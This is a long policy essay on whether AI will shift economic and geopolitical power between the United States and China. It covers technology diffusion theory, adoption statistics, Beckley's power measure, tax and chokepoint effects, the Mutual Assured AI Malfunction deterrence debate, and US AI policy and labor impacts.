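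Japan never took economic leadership from the United States, although leading-sector theory predicts that it should have. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors in the 1980s, but Japan's total factor productivity (TFP) growth fell from 2.4 percent a year between 1983 and 1991 to 0.2 percent a year in the 1990s. Computers spread further through the American economy than through Japan's, which Ding attributes to a wider base of Americans with computer engineering skills.

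Critics dispute the Japanese case most. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains reviews of the book and Ding's reply. One reviewer, David Kang, argues that Japan was never likely to catch up because it had far fewer people, and that its failure to reform its economy explains more than computers do. Ding answers that Japan's GDP reached 71 percent of the American figure in the early 1990s, closer than China's 65 percent or so today. Population also doesn't explain the sudden drop in Japan's productivity growth, though the failure to reform or the collapse of Japanese share and property prices around 1990 might. Sharma and Goswami add that the United States was in a global rivalry with the Soviet Union, while Japan faced only regional threats, so fear may have done more to drive American adoption than Ding allows.

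Ding also uses the early postwar Soviet Union, in a 2023 article, to argue that a state's ability to spread innovations is a better guide to its long-term growth than its ability to produce them. The article is listed in *Research*, a list of his publications with abstracts.

### How ordinary firms come to use a technology

Firms can rarely use a new general-purpose technology as it first arrives. Someone has to adapt it to each firm's equipment, and its developers have to learn what firms need. Ding therefore most emphasizes what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training systems that widen the pool of engineers who can work with the technology. He told China Leadership Monitor that these institutions fill talent shortages and also pass information between a technology's developers and the industries that apply it. Joint work between universities and companies does the same.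 Standards also help, because a firm that can buy interchangeable parts or hire an engineer who knows the standard steps doesn't have to solve every problem from scratch.

In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, only 7 percent used AI significantly and 27 percent did not use it at all. The firms named a lack of AI skills as the main barrier to wider use, followed by incompatible systems.

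Ding also tested the link between skills and adoption statistically, looking beyond the great powers. He compared developed and emerging economies from 1995 to 2020 and found that those with stronger software engineering education made more use of computers. This supports the link, although the influence could also run partly the other way, since a country with many computers has more reason to open computer science departments. The test does not cover whether adoption then changes a country's standing, and the evidence for that claim comes from the three historical cases.

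Two of the reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, object that Ding identifies good training systems partly by their results. If a country's institutions count as effective because the technology spread there, the theory is hard to disprove. Ding concedes that he does not specify which arrangements work. He says they kept the same function as their form changed from night lectures to computer science degrees. He suggests that decentralized systems may respond faster to new demands for skills, but leaves this for others to test.

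Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. There are some early indicators, however. Ding cites research based on the number of patent classes in which a technology's vocabulary appears, and a study of job advertisements in which machine learning looked more general-purpose than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain.

### AI use in the United States and China

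Ding argued in 2024 that China was much better at producing AI than at using it. The figures below come from his essay, the Council on Foreign Relations, Qian and Liu's *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), and IT:U's *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*.

| Measure | United States | China | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that regularly use generative AI | 65% | 83% | cited in 2025 |
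| Firms with AI in "deep implementation" | 24% | 19% | cited in 2025 |
| New Python code written with AI | 29% | 12% | end of 2024 |
| Firms that use cloud computing | over 85% | less than half the US rate | 2018 |
| Share of the world's top AI researchers, by employer | 32% | 37% | 2026 |

The first two rows measure how many firms use AI and how thoroughly. Deep implementation means that a firm has automated a process from end to end and redesigned the work around it. This matters more for Ding's theory than occasional use of a chatbot. The percentages in both rows are unreliable. Qian and Liu take them from another source, and elsewhere in the same paper they cite a 2023 news report that puts adoption among Chinese enterprises at 15 percent. Adoption has grown since 2023, but the wide gap between the figures suggests that the two sources also counted different firms or different kinds of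 use.

The figures for code are the most comparable between the two countries, because the researchers used one method to detect AI-written functions in both. They looked only at Python code in open-source projects on GitHub, so the result is weak evidence about AI use in private company software and no evidence about its use in hospitals or factories. The result is also two years old. In Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, Johannes Wachs, one of the researchers, explains that Chinese and Russian users had been blocked from leading models by their own governments or by the AI providers. He expected Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which came out after the data ended, to narrow the gap quickly.

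Microsoft measures use by people instead of firms. It estimates that 16.3 percent of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United States ranked 24th, while the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top. The measure counts a student who asks one question the same as an engineer who works with AI all day. But it shows that a country can use AI widely without developing the leading models.

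China installs about 52 percent of the world's new industrial robots each year, according to Qian and Liu. This figure doesn't measure how many robots China has per worker or how many use advanced AI. Many industrial robots just repeat a programmed movement, and China also has more factories to put them in. Even so, the installations matter because AI can raise physical output only through machines or people.

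The newest figures on AI skills cover top researchers, who matter most for invention. Ding's theory gives more weight to the much larger group of people who can apply AI in ordinary companies, but the evidence on them is older. In 2024 he put China's pool of AI practitioners at less than half the size of the American one and cited a Chinese ministry's estimate that the country needed 5 million more. From 2015 to 2019, the United States also produced more than twice as many AI papers with both university and company authors as China did.

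China's lag in AI adoption was well documented up to about 2024, but more recent figures are too mixed to show whether it persists. China has a lot to gain from catching up, since its total factor productivity growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7 percent in the decade after.

### Whether AI resembles steam and electricity

Unlike a steam engine, AI can increasingly help design better versions of itself and show users how to install them. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers, which would make its ability to copy itself the main force behind its spread. A firm that can't hire an AI engineer might then have AI do the engineer's job, and the training systems at the center of Ding's theory would matter much less.

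Qian and Liu's simulation contains an extreme version of this idea, in which AI produces goods and services alongside people:

Y = φH × N^α × [(1 − ω) × R]^(1−α) + φA × A^α × [ω × R × (1 + δ × s)]^(1−α)

The first term is the output of N workers, and the second is the output of A AI agents. R is the capital stock, ω is the share of it that the agents use, and φH and φA are the efficiencies of people and AI. α is labor's share of output, s is AI's maturity on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ sets how much maturity helps. The second term doesn't include human workers, so training more of them would not raise AI's output.

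Output grows much faster in this version than when people do all the work, though that follows largely from the assumptions. The paper estimates the initial number of agents from the number of people using AI, which gives China about 150 million agents and the United States about 45 million. It concludes that China could catch up with and perhaps partly overtake the United States, even though American companies built more of the leading models. The numbers are too rough to serve as a forecast, but they show that AI could replace labor without giving an advantage to the country that invented it.

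The inventor would gain the most only if it kept its best AI from rivals or improved it faster than they could copy it. Withholding AI is easier than withholding steam engines was, because developers can run a model on their own servers and refuse customers in certain countries, as some already do. In RAND's intelligence-explosion simulations, the inventor improves its AI faster than rivals can copy it.

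The usual reply is that an economy can't reorganize as fast as a model can improve. A better battery design still needs a factory, and the factory needs permits and equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that some companies may also postpone buying AI because it is changing so quickly. Regulation can slow adoption further. Ding describes how China's data rules and internet censorship kept small businesses off foreign cloud services, while large state-owned companies hesitated to use outside data centers because they feared leaks.

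Software should be the easiest place for AI to raise productivity, since it needs no new factories. By the end of 2024, AI was writing 29 percent of new Python code in the United States, but IT:U reports that it had raised programmers' productivity by an average of only 3.6 percent across the countries studied. Coding agents have become far more capable since then, so the increase is probably larger now, though slow human review has limited the gain at Anthropic.

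Much of this dispute depends on how long rivals need to obtain comparable AI and how long an economy needs to reorganize around it. If rivals need one year and reorganization takes ten, the inventor has only a short head start, and a country with better-trained workers could easily overtake it. If rivals need five years and AI has cut reorganization to two, the inventor finishes reorganizing three years before its rivals can begin.

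Ding's argument would be stronger if countries with access to the same models had very different productivity growth, and if the differences followed technical training more closely than the location of AI companies. It would also be stronger if firms kept naming skills as their main obstacle even as the models improved. The opposing view would gain support if small firms without AI specialists caught up with large ones, which used AI more in the European survey. It would also gain support if the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew while AI did more of the research, especially if American productivity pulled ahead of that in countries that used AI just as widely. China's share of AI patents, nearly 70 percent of those granted worldwide in 2024–2025, doesn't help decide between the two views because patents measure invention rather than use.

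## How economic weight becomes power over other states

A country can increase its output by inventing AI or by using it widely, but the extra output gives it power over other states only if its government can draw on it. Kitchen observes in *Methods of National Power Analysis* that the United States has extraordinary resources of every kind, yet has often fallen short of its foreign policy aims in recent years.

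### The surplus after a country's costs

Every country uses part of its output to keep itself running. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that GDP and population are misleading measures of power because they leave out these costs. He would subtract what a country spends on producing its goods, looking after its people and keeping order at home. In 1839 China had a larger economy than Britain but far more people to feed, and it lost the First Opium War.

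Few countries publish figures for all these costs, so Beckley uses a proxy:

power = GDP × GDP per head

He built it on a suggestion by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics*. GDP measures a country's size, and GDP per head stands in for its efficiency, since a country whose people each produce little must use most of its output to meet their basic needs.

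In October, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published new forecasts for 2026, and Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) charts the IMF's GDP totals. The table shows Beckley's measure, calculated from the IMF's figures first at market exchange rates and then at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for lower prices in China.

| Measure | United States | China | US figure ÷ China's |
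|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, market rates | $32.6 trillion | $21.5 trillion | 1.5 |
| GDP per head, market rates | $95,212 | $15,371 | 6.2 |
| Beckley's measure, market rates | 3.11 × 10^18 | 0.33 × 10^18 | 9.4 |
| GDP, PPP | $32.6 trillion | $44.6 trillion | 0.7 |
| GDP per head, PPP | $95,212 | $31,786 | 3.0 |
| Beckley's measure, PPP | 3.11 × 10^18 | 1.42 × 10^18 | 2.2 |

The American lead shrinks from 9.4 to 2.2 because the price adjustment enters the formula twice. Market rates are a better guide to what a government can buy or lend abroad, while PPP is a better guide to what it can get at home, such as soldiers and power stations. The formula also doesn't measure an actual surplus. If each country set aside $5,000 a year for each person's needs, for example, the United States would have about $30.9 trillion left and China $14.5 trillion at market rates, a ratio of only 2.1. Beckley's measure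 is therefore more useful for ranking countries than for estimating how many times stronger one is than another.

Beckley thinks net measures reveal China's weaknesses. The Strategy Bridge applies his measure and concludes that China is a stronger rival than any the United States faced in the twentieth century. Both can be right, because China could be far behind the United States and still be closer to it than earlier rivals were.

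AI could make GDP times GDP per head a less reliable measure of a country's economic surplus. The measure equals GDP squared divided by population, so if AI doubled a country's output and its population stayed the same, its score would quadruple, but the real surplus might grow much less. AI chips lose their value within a few years, and GDP counts their replacements as output even though they only keep the economy where it was. If machines did most of the work, GDP per head would also no longer show how productive people are.

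### Revenue and bargaining power in an automated economy

A government can use the surplus only if it can collect some of it. Rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages, and AI that replaced workers would shift income to the owners of chips, software and robots.

Suppose that wages make up 60 percent of output and capital income the other 40 percent, and that the government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. It collects 24 percent of output. If AI cut wages to 20 percent of output, the government would collect 18 percent at the same tax rates, and output would have to grow by a third to restore its revenue. Very fast growth would make up the loss, but automation that displaced many workers and raised output only slightly would reduce the government's revenue even as the economy grew.

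The US government is more exposed to this shift than China's. About half of US federal revenue comes from individual income tax, about a third from payroll taxes, and only about a tenth from corporate income tax. China relies more on value-added tax and corporate taxes. However, its social insurance contributions also depend on wages, and people who lose their wages buy less, which reduces value-added tax revenue.

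Governments could tax capital more heavily, but companies can move profits between countries more easily than workers can move. In 2015 Ireland's GDP was 43 percent larger than its modified national income, a statistic the Irish central bank devised to remove distortions caused by foreign multinationals. A country could likewise appear to have an enormous AI economy but be able to tax only a small part of it. Data centers are harder to move once built, so a government could tax the buildings or their electricity, or take shares in the companies.

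Workers have some power over a government because it needs their labor, their taxes and, in wartime, their military service. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that governments built the welfare state, including pensions, unemployment insurance and public education, because industrialization had destroyed traditional ways of life and raised the threat of socialist revolution. If AI and robots could do both the work and the fighting, he argues, elites would have reason to undo those reforms and no reason to pay for a universal basic income.

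Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. It would not necessarily make a state stronger abroad. A government that could ignore its citizens might spend more of the country's output on weapons or foreign loans. But in Carvalho's scenario AI brings no surge of growth, and GDP could even shrink because he expects people to put less effort into learning skills once AI outperforms them.

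Oil states are the nearest existing comparison. A government that lives on oil revenue has less need to tax its people, so they have less bargaining power when they demand a say in how it rules. The evidence for this is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally lead to dictatorship. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Brückner, Bou Habib and Lokanc (2023), in *Natural Resources, State Ownership, and Economic Development*, found that countries rich in resources have higher GDP per head and less poverty on average. This result doesn't test bargaining power, but it counts against the assumption that such governments leave their people poor.

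Another difference is that most oil states own their oil, while private companies own most AI capital. A government that came to rely on taxing that capital would depend on a few large taxpayers instead of many small ones. The comparison may also understate how little a government would need its people, because oil states still need soldiers, police and officials, and AGI combined with capable robots might replace them too.

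### Chokepoints

A state can also gain power by supplying something that others can't easily do without. The economist Albert Hirschman made this argument about trade in 1945, as Liu and Yang (2025) recount in *International Power*. They find that when threats to disrupt trade become more credible, the countries involved engage and negotiate more. Such a threat may therefore work without anyone carrying it out.

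The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), apply the idea to global networks. Networks for payments or data tend to form around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining the hubs with the most users. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. A government also needs laws and agencies that let it use its authority over a hub.

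A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has both kinds of control over its customers, because it can see their requests and cut off their access. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States make access to its technology conditional on alignment with US security interests. It also warns that a competitor with a large share of the world's AI market could gain the same leverage. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken this control because users can run them on their own machines. A supplier's remaining leverage would then come mostly from the chips or the minerals needed to make them.

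Using a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to build a substitute. Suppose a country would lose $50 billion a year without foreign AI, and estimates a 2 percent chance of losing access in any year. Its expected loss is $1 billion a year, so a domestic substitute that costs an extra $4 billion a year would cost more than it saves. If the supplier then cuts off a neighboring country and the estimated risk rises to 10 percent, the expected loss becomes $5 billion a year and the substitute is worth building. The supplier also can no longer monitor what the neighbor used to send through the hub.

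Countries sometimes prepare for a cutoff before they have experienced one. Liu and Yang find that countries whose relations are worsening adjust their trade in anticipation of future disputes. Russia began building an alternative to SWIFT in 2014, when Western politicians were discussing whether to disconnect its banks, and China opened its own international payment system the following year. But it is hard to get people to use a substitute. INSTEX, which European governments created in 2019 to keep up trade with Iran despite American sanctions, completed only one transaction before they closed it.

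Frontier AI may be harder to replace than a payment system. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes how the European Union, India, Japan and others are trying to gain an advantage in at least one part of the AI supply chain so that they depend less on Washington and Beijing. He doubts they can succeed if frontier models continue to need huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips and China had 15 percent. Another country might still manage with a cheaper model that was good enough for most work. The country with the best models would then have leverage only over the work that the cheaper model couldn't do well enough.

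### AI companies and the state

Private companies own most of the models and data centers that would give the United States this leverage. Segal contrasts AI with nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, where public money drove the main discoveries. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, about 3 percent of what private investors spent on AI in 2024. The leading companies also understand their systems better than regulators do, so a sudden advance could surprise the government.

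Segal thinks AI companies could use this position against weaker states, for example by withdrawing access to models during a dispute over taxes or content rules. Carvalho compares such a withdrawal to a national strike. A small country whose hospitals and tax office ran on one company's AI might give in to that company more readily than to a foreign government.

The company's own government is a much more difficult opponent. It can refuse permits, cancel contracts, prosecute executives or take over data centers by force, and no AI company has an army. From late 2025 into early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Segal regards as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. At the same time, the US military was relying on Claude to support its operations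 in Iran.

That reliance would grow if one company came to dominate. CNAS warns that a provider too big to fail could weaken the government's ability to protect national security. If many providers competed, no single company could hold out against the government, but CNAS expects officials would find it harder to control access to powerful AI and coordinate safety practices.

Carvalho expects security concerns to push governments and AI companies into partnership, with the largest companies becoming part of the security state. China is already closer to this. Segal says the Communist Party is clearly in command there, even though its interests and those of technology companies sometimes diverge, and he considers the stability of that relationship an advantage for China. The American government's control over its AI companies is less predictable, and he warns that politicizing its dealings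 with them could make foreign partners trust American technology less. But while the companies' chips and staff are in the United States, the government probably has the final say if it is willing to accept the consequences. AGI could change that by giving a company its own means of cyberattack or political influence before officials understood what it had.

### How rivals could stop a leader

A rival that expected to lose this contest might try to stop the leader first. The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale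 AI.

The paper argues that a state racing to superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it may be able to overpower them if it keeps control of the system and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. Rivals therefore have reason to act before the project is complete. They could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and finally bomb the data centers. A state that expected such a response would have little to gain from racing. The paper recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build large data centers far from cities and allow some inspection, so that an attack would be less likely to start a wider war.

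Clancy and Naugle point to Iran's use of drones against data centers as evidence that they are possible targets, and they list datasets and skilled workers among the others. A skilled workforce is expensive and slow to replace, so losing it could do more lasting damage than losing a building. But strikes by a country already at war show only that data centers are vulnerable, not that a threat to bomb them would restrain a nuclear-armed state in peacetime.

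Rivals would also have to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states would find it harder to monitor one another's progress than the plan assumes. Satellites can find a large data center but not a better algorithm. A state might attack a harmless project by mistake or miss a dangerous one. It would have to carry out this kind of sabotage before any harm occurred, based on a forecast, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that is hard to mistake for anything else.

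Even successful sabotage might only delay a developer, which can keep copies of a model in several places and spread its training across many sites. Fear of attack also gives the developer a reason to hide its work and hurry. Defenders of the plan can reply that the threat only needs to make racing look unattractive, and that even a delay gives governments time to negotiate. The threat is plausible for small acts of sabotage, which states already commit against one another, but much less so for bombing, because the leader could retaliate and the follower would risk nuclear war to prevent something that might never happen.

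The threat of a strike is least suited to countering a purely economic lead. A training run has a location and an end date, but economic growth is spread across thousands of factories and many years, with no obvious moment when rivals must strike. A follower's nuclear weapons could still deter an invasion, but they would do little to stop the leader from setting the terms of trade.

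## How far Washington treats AI-driven economic change as a priority

The United States leads in AI, and most of its official AI policy aims to keep that lead. Building and selling AI qualifies as a strategic priority because the administration has stated the aim, funded it and accepted some trade-offs to pursue it. Officials also compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, which changed where people worked, what they earned and how states raised money, but they have done much less to prepare for such changes.

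### The stated aims

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 begins by claiming that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its three pillars are faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the plan's premise is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and security benefits for decades. The plan therefore aims to win an industry, though a broad one that ranges from power stations to applications.

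The plan also deals with workers, and the Department of Labor welcomed two sections that give it a role. One covers training people to build AI infrastructure, which serves the industry. The other covers preparing workers for AI, which comes closer to managing an economy-wide change. According to Hujber, the plan calls for wider AI skills, retraining, and a research hub to assess AI's effect on the labor market. But lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government for *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025) found nothing in the plan about pay, discrimination or other legal problems that AI can cause at work.

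The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) has the wider aim of keeping America "the world's strongest, richest, most powerful, and most successful country", and AI could affect every part of that. According to MeriTalk, the strategy also calls for rebalancing economic relations with China. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, cites the earlier strategy and is more specific about technology. It urges the country to move decisively to keep its technological advantage, and it treats the economic potential of new technologies as a reason to develop and buy them faster.

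The National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which the White House (2026) sent to Congress in March 2026, comes closest to combining both aims. It asks Congress to strengthen the workforce, address the effects of data centers on nearby communities, protect children and prevent censorship. It also proposes a national standard that would override some state AI laws. This would mainly help AI companies, by sparing them fifty sets of requirements. EY notes that the framework grew out of a December 2025 executive order that promised "minimally burdensome" federal rules. The framework was still only a proposal in July 2026.

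The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, deals with the safety of the most advanced models. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee all this. The accord is voluntary and leaves open whether Congress should later write these measures into law. None of the reported terms concerns jobs, wages or taxes. Yet on the same day Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

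### A second Great Divergence

The president's Council of Economic Advisers took that comparison more seriously in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026). Historians use the term Great Divergence for the period when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and the Council asks whether AI could cause a second one. It compares countries by their investment in AI, the performance of their models and their use of AI, and ranks the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third.

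These rankings don't show that a divergence has begun. The Council itself cites a Microsoft estimate that only 11 months separate the best American models from the best Israeli ones, with China and four other countries in between. An 11-month lead would matter as much as Britain's industrial lead, which lasted for generations, only if AI progress sped up further AI progress, as in RAND's intelligence-explosion runs, or if some countries used the technology far better than others. The Council also finds it unsurprising that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown more than twice as fast as the G7 countries, but its growth figures end in September 2025, before the partnership existed.

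The Council relies on other people's estimates of the size of the effect. These come from academic economists (Acemoglu, Alonso and colleagues, Aldasoro and colleagues, and Robin Hanson), the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the bank Goldman Sachs, and three forecasting and consulting firms: Oxford Economics, McKinsey and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). The last column converts each ten-year or eight-year total into a yearly rate.

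| Estimate | Effect on GDP | Period | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years | 0.1–0.2% |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% | 10 years | 0.1% |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8–4% | 8 years | 0.2–0.5% |
| McKinsey | 2.4–4.1% | long run | no date |
| Alonso and colleagues | 4.7–19.5% | long run | no date |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 10 years | 0.7% |
| PwC | 1–15% | 10 years | 0.1–1.4% |
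| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20–45% | 10 years | 1.8–3.8% |
| Hanson | 45% or more | every year | total growth of 45% or more |

The Council summarizes the estimates as ranging from 1 percent to more than 45 percent, which understates how far apart they are. Hanson's figure is a yearly growth rate, as the Council acknowledges in a note under its table, while the others are one-time increases in the level of GDP. An economy growing by 45 percent a year would be 41 times as large after ten years, so the true range over a decade is from 1 percent to about 4,000 percent.

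Hanson's estimate is so high because he assumes machines can do everything people do, while the other studies assume AI replaces only some human labor. The Council accepts that full replacement would bring explosive growth and "a very different world". It also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build AGI or superintelligence. It places AGI "generally outside the scope" of its analysis but calls the subject important and worth further study.

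This was a defensible choice for a report about what economists could already measure. In January the Council could still write that AI agents could not carry out substantive projects alone or fully replace a remote executive assistant. But it also reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, and by December METR's estimate of that length had reached about a work week.

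The Council also can't really answer its own question if it leaves out AGI. American GDP is about 1.5 times China's at market exchange rates. If AI raised American output by 7 percent and Chinese output not at all, the ratio would rise to 1.6. Even a 45 percent increase, the top of the ten-year estimates, would raise it only to 2.2, again assuming no gain in China. These changes would be large by ordinary standards, but little like the Industrial Revolution. A second Great Divergence between the two countries would probably require something closer to Hanson's scenario.

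### Why the investment estimates differ

The Council found that AI-related investment had raised GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the Council under President Barack Obama, reached a much smaller figure in November 2026. He estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) that the data center boom had by itself raised GDP by about 0.3 percent.

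Part of the gap arises because the Council's 1.3 percent is an annualized growth rate, while Furman's 0.3 percent is a difference in the level of GDP. An annualized rate is what growth would be if the pace continued for a full year. If investment added to growth at the Council's rate for only six months, GDP would be about 0.65 percent higher. (A footnote in the Council's report describes the 1.3 percent as an effect on the level of GDP, which would be correct only after a year at that pace.) Furman's figure compares GDP in the third quarter of 2026 with what it would have been without the boom.

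Imports account for most of the rest. GDP counts only what a country produces at home, so when an American company buys $100 of data center equipment and construction, $75 of it imported, GDP rises by $25. Furman assumes that 75 percent of spending in the boom as a whole is imported, with about 90 percent for computers and 10 percent for construction. Spending on data centers and their equipment had risen by 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, which happens to match the Council's number. About 1 point of that went to imported equipment, leaving 0.3 points that added to GDP.

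The Council doesn't explain how it calculated its figure, but it seems to have included imported equipment. Investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of GDP and grew at an annual rate of 28 percent in early 2025. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 1.1 percentage points to GDP growth before subtracting imports, close to the Council's figure of 1.3.

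Furman also accounts for how the economy would have performed without the boom. He used FRB/US, a model that the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasting. In the model, extra demand leads the Fed to keep interest rates higher, which holds back housing and other investment that depends on borrowing. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported Furman's earlier calculation that growth excluding technology investment was almost zero. He made the same point then, cautioning that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of what it contributed (Fortune, 2025).

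Including the stock market raises his estimate, because people whose shares have gained value spend more. Together the two effects lifted GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If data center investment fell back to its trend and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after. The IMF (2026) leaves open whether the boom is a short-lived bubble or the start of a lasting rise in productivity.

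Neither estimate includes output from using AI. Building a data center raises GDP even if the center then stands empty. Acemoglu's forecast concerns what AI adds to the economy once firms use it, so the Council was wrong to suggest that 1.3 percent seems to rule out the lowest long-run forecasts.

### Money for building and money for workers

Most of the money behind the AI boom is private. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will make more than $800 billion in capital investments in 2026, and that the American buildout will require $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. The federal government's largest contribution may be tax deferral. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of data center equipment in the year they buy it.

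A company that buys $1 billion of servers can therefore reduce its tax bill by $210 million at once, at the 21 percent corporate rate. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $42 million a year. The total is the same, but having the money sooner is worth about $19 million at 5 percent interest. The tax break is only partly a response to AI. It restores an older one and applies to many kinds of equipment, so something like it would probably have passed anyway.

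Direct federal spending is more clearly about AI. The Wilson Center lists about $1.9 billion available for electricity grid upgrades and $380 million from the National Science Foundation for automated laboratories. The Council also cites more than $1 billion in the tax law for various AI initiatives. For workers, the Labor Department has announced about $50 million in Rapid Reskill grants, an AI literacy guide and an apprenticeship website.

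At $5,000 a person, the $50 million in reskilling grants would retrain 10,000 people in a labor force of about 170 million. The grid program alone is 38 times as large. If companies used the immediate deduction for $200 billion of equipment a year, they would gain about $3.8 billion, or 76 times the grants. That $200 billion is less than a quarter of what Furman estimates they spend on data centers and their contents. The comparison is a little unfair because it omits older training programs and unemployment insurance, which would also help people who lost work to AI. But those programs would exist without AI, so they aren't evidence of a response to it.

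The Council's account of the administration's AI policy covers tax cuts, trade deals, deregulation and energy. It includes no program for displaced workers, no income support and no plan for replacing taxes on wages. Even the section on adoption is about supplying electricity to data centers. If Ding is right that a wide base of skills decides which country gains most from a general-purpose technology, this is a weakness in the administration's plan for winning the AI competition as well as in its preparation for economic disruption.

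Tax policy also favors machines over workers. A company can now deduct the full price of a server immediately, as it has always done with wages. But it pays a 7.65 percent payroll tax on most wages and no comparable federal tax on the server. A government that expected AI to replace many workers would have reason to reconsider this difference, because it encourages companies to replace workers and each replacement reduces payroll tax revenue.

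The administration appears to be counting on growth to protect its revenue. The Council estimates that deregulation could raise GDP by 6 to 17 percent by 2045. If AI moved a large share of income from wages to more lightly taxed capital, growth of that size might not be enough to maintain revenue. Faster growth from AI could easily make up the shortfall, but the Council does not examine whether it would.

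The administration has taken on state governments, including Republican ones, on behalf of the AI industry, but it has not taken on a comparable fight for workers. In January 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

Members of Congress have proposed going further on jobs. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large companies to report to the Labor Department how AI was affecting their workforces, including layoffs. The bill would cost little and would mainly produce information. A month earlier Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a "robot tax" on large companies and a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. The tax would raise revenue from automation, but it would also discourage firms from adopting AI, and officials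 would have to decide which software counts as a robot. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, runs to more than 250 pages, but the main provisions EY describes are audits, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

### Jobs so far

The clearest signs of job losses are among young white-collar workers. The Council cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found falling employment among early-career workers in occupations such as coding and customer service. Other studies it cites found no link between AI exposure and unemployment, or found job losses where AI replaces workers directly and gains where it assists them. Overall unemployment was 4.4 percent in December 2025.

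Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view with later data. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, completed most of their analysis in June and found small and somewhat mixed effects on the labor market. They also expect that most of the transition is still to come.

Jobs that firms never create are harder to detect than jobs they cut. A firm can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off, and a graduate who takes a job in a shop instead doesn't count as unemployed, so a low unemployment rate is weak evidence that AI has had no effect on white-collar work. To measure the effect, economists have to estimate how many people firms would have hired without AI. That number also depends on interest rates and on how much firms hired during the pandemic, so a shortfall in hiring is only weak evidence of an effect from AI.

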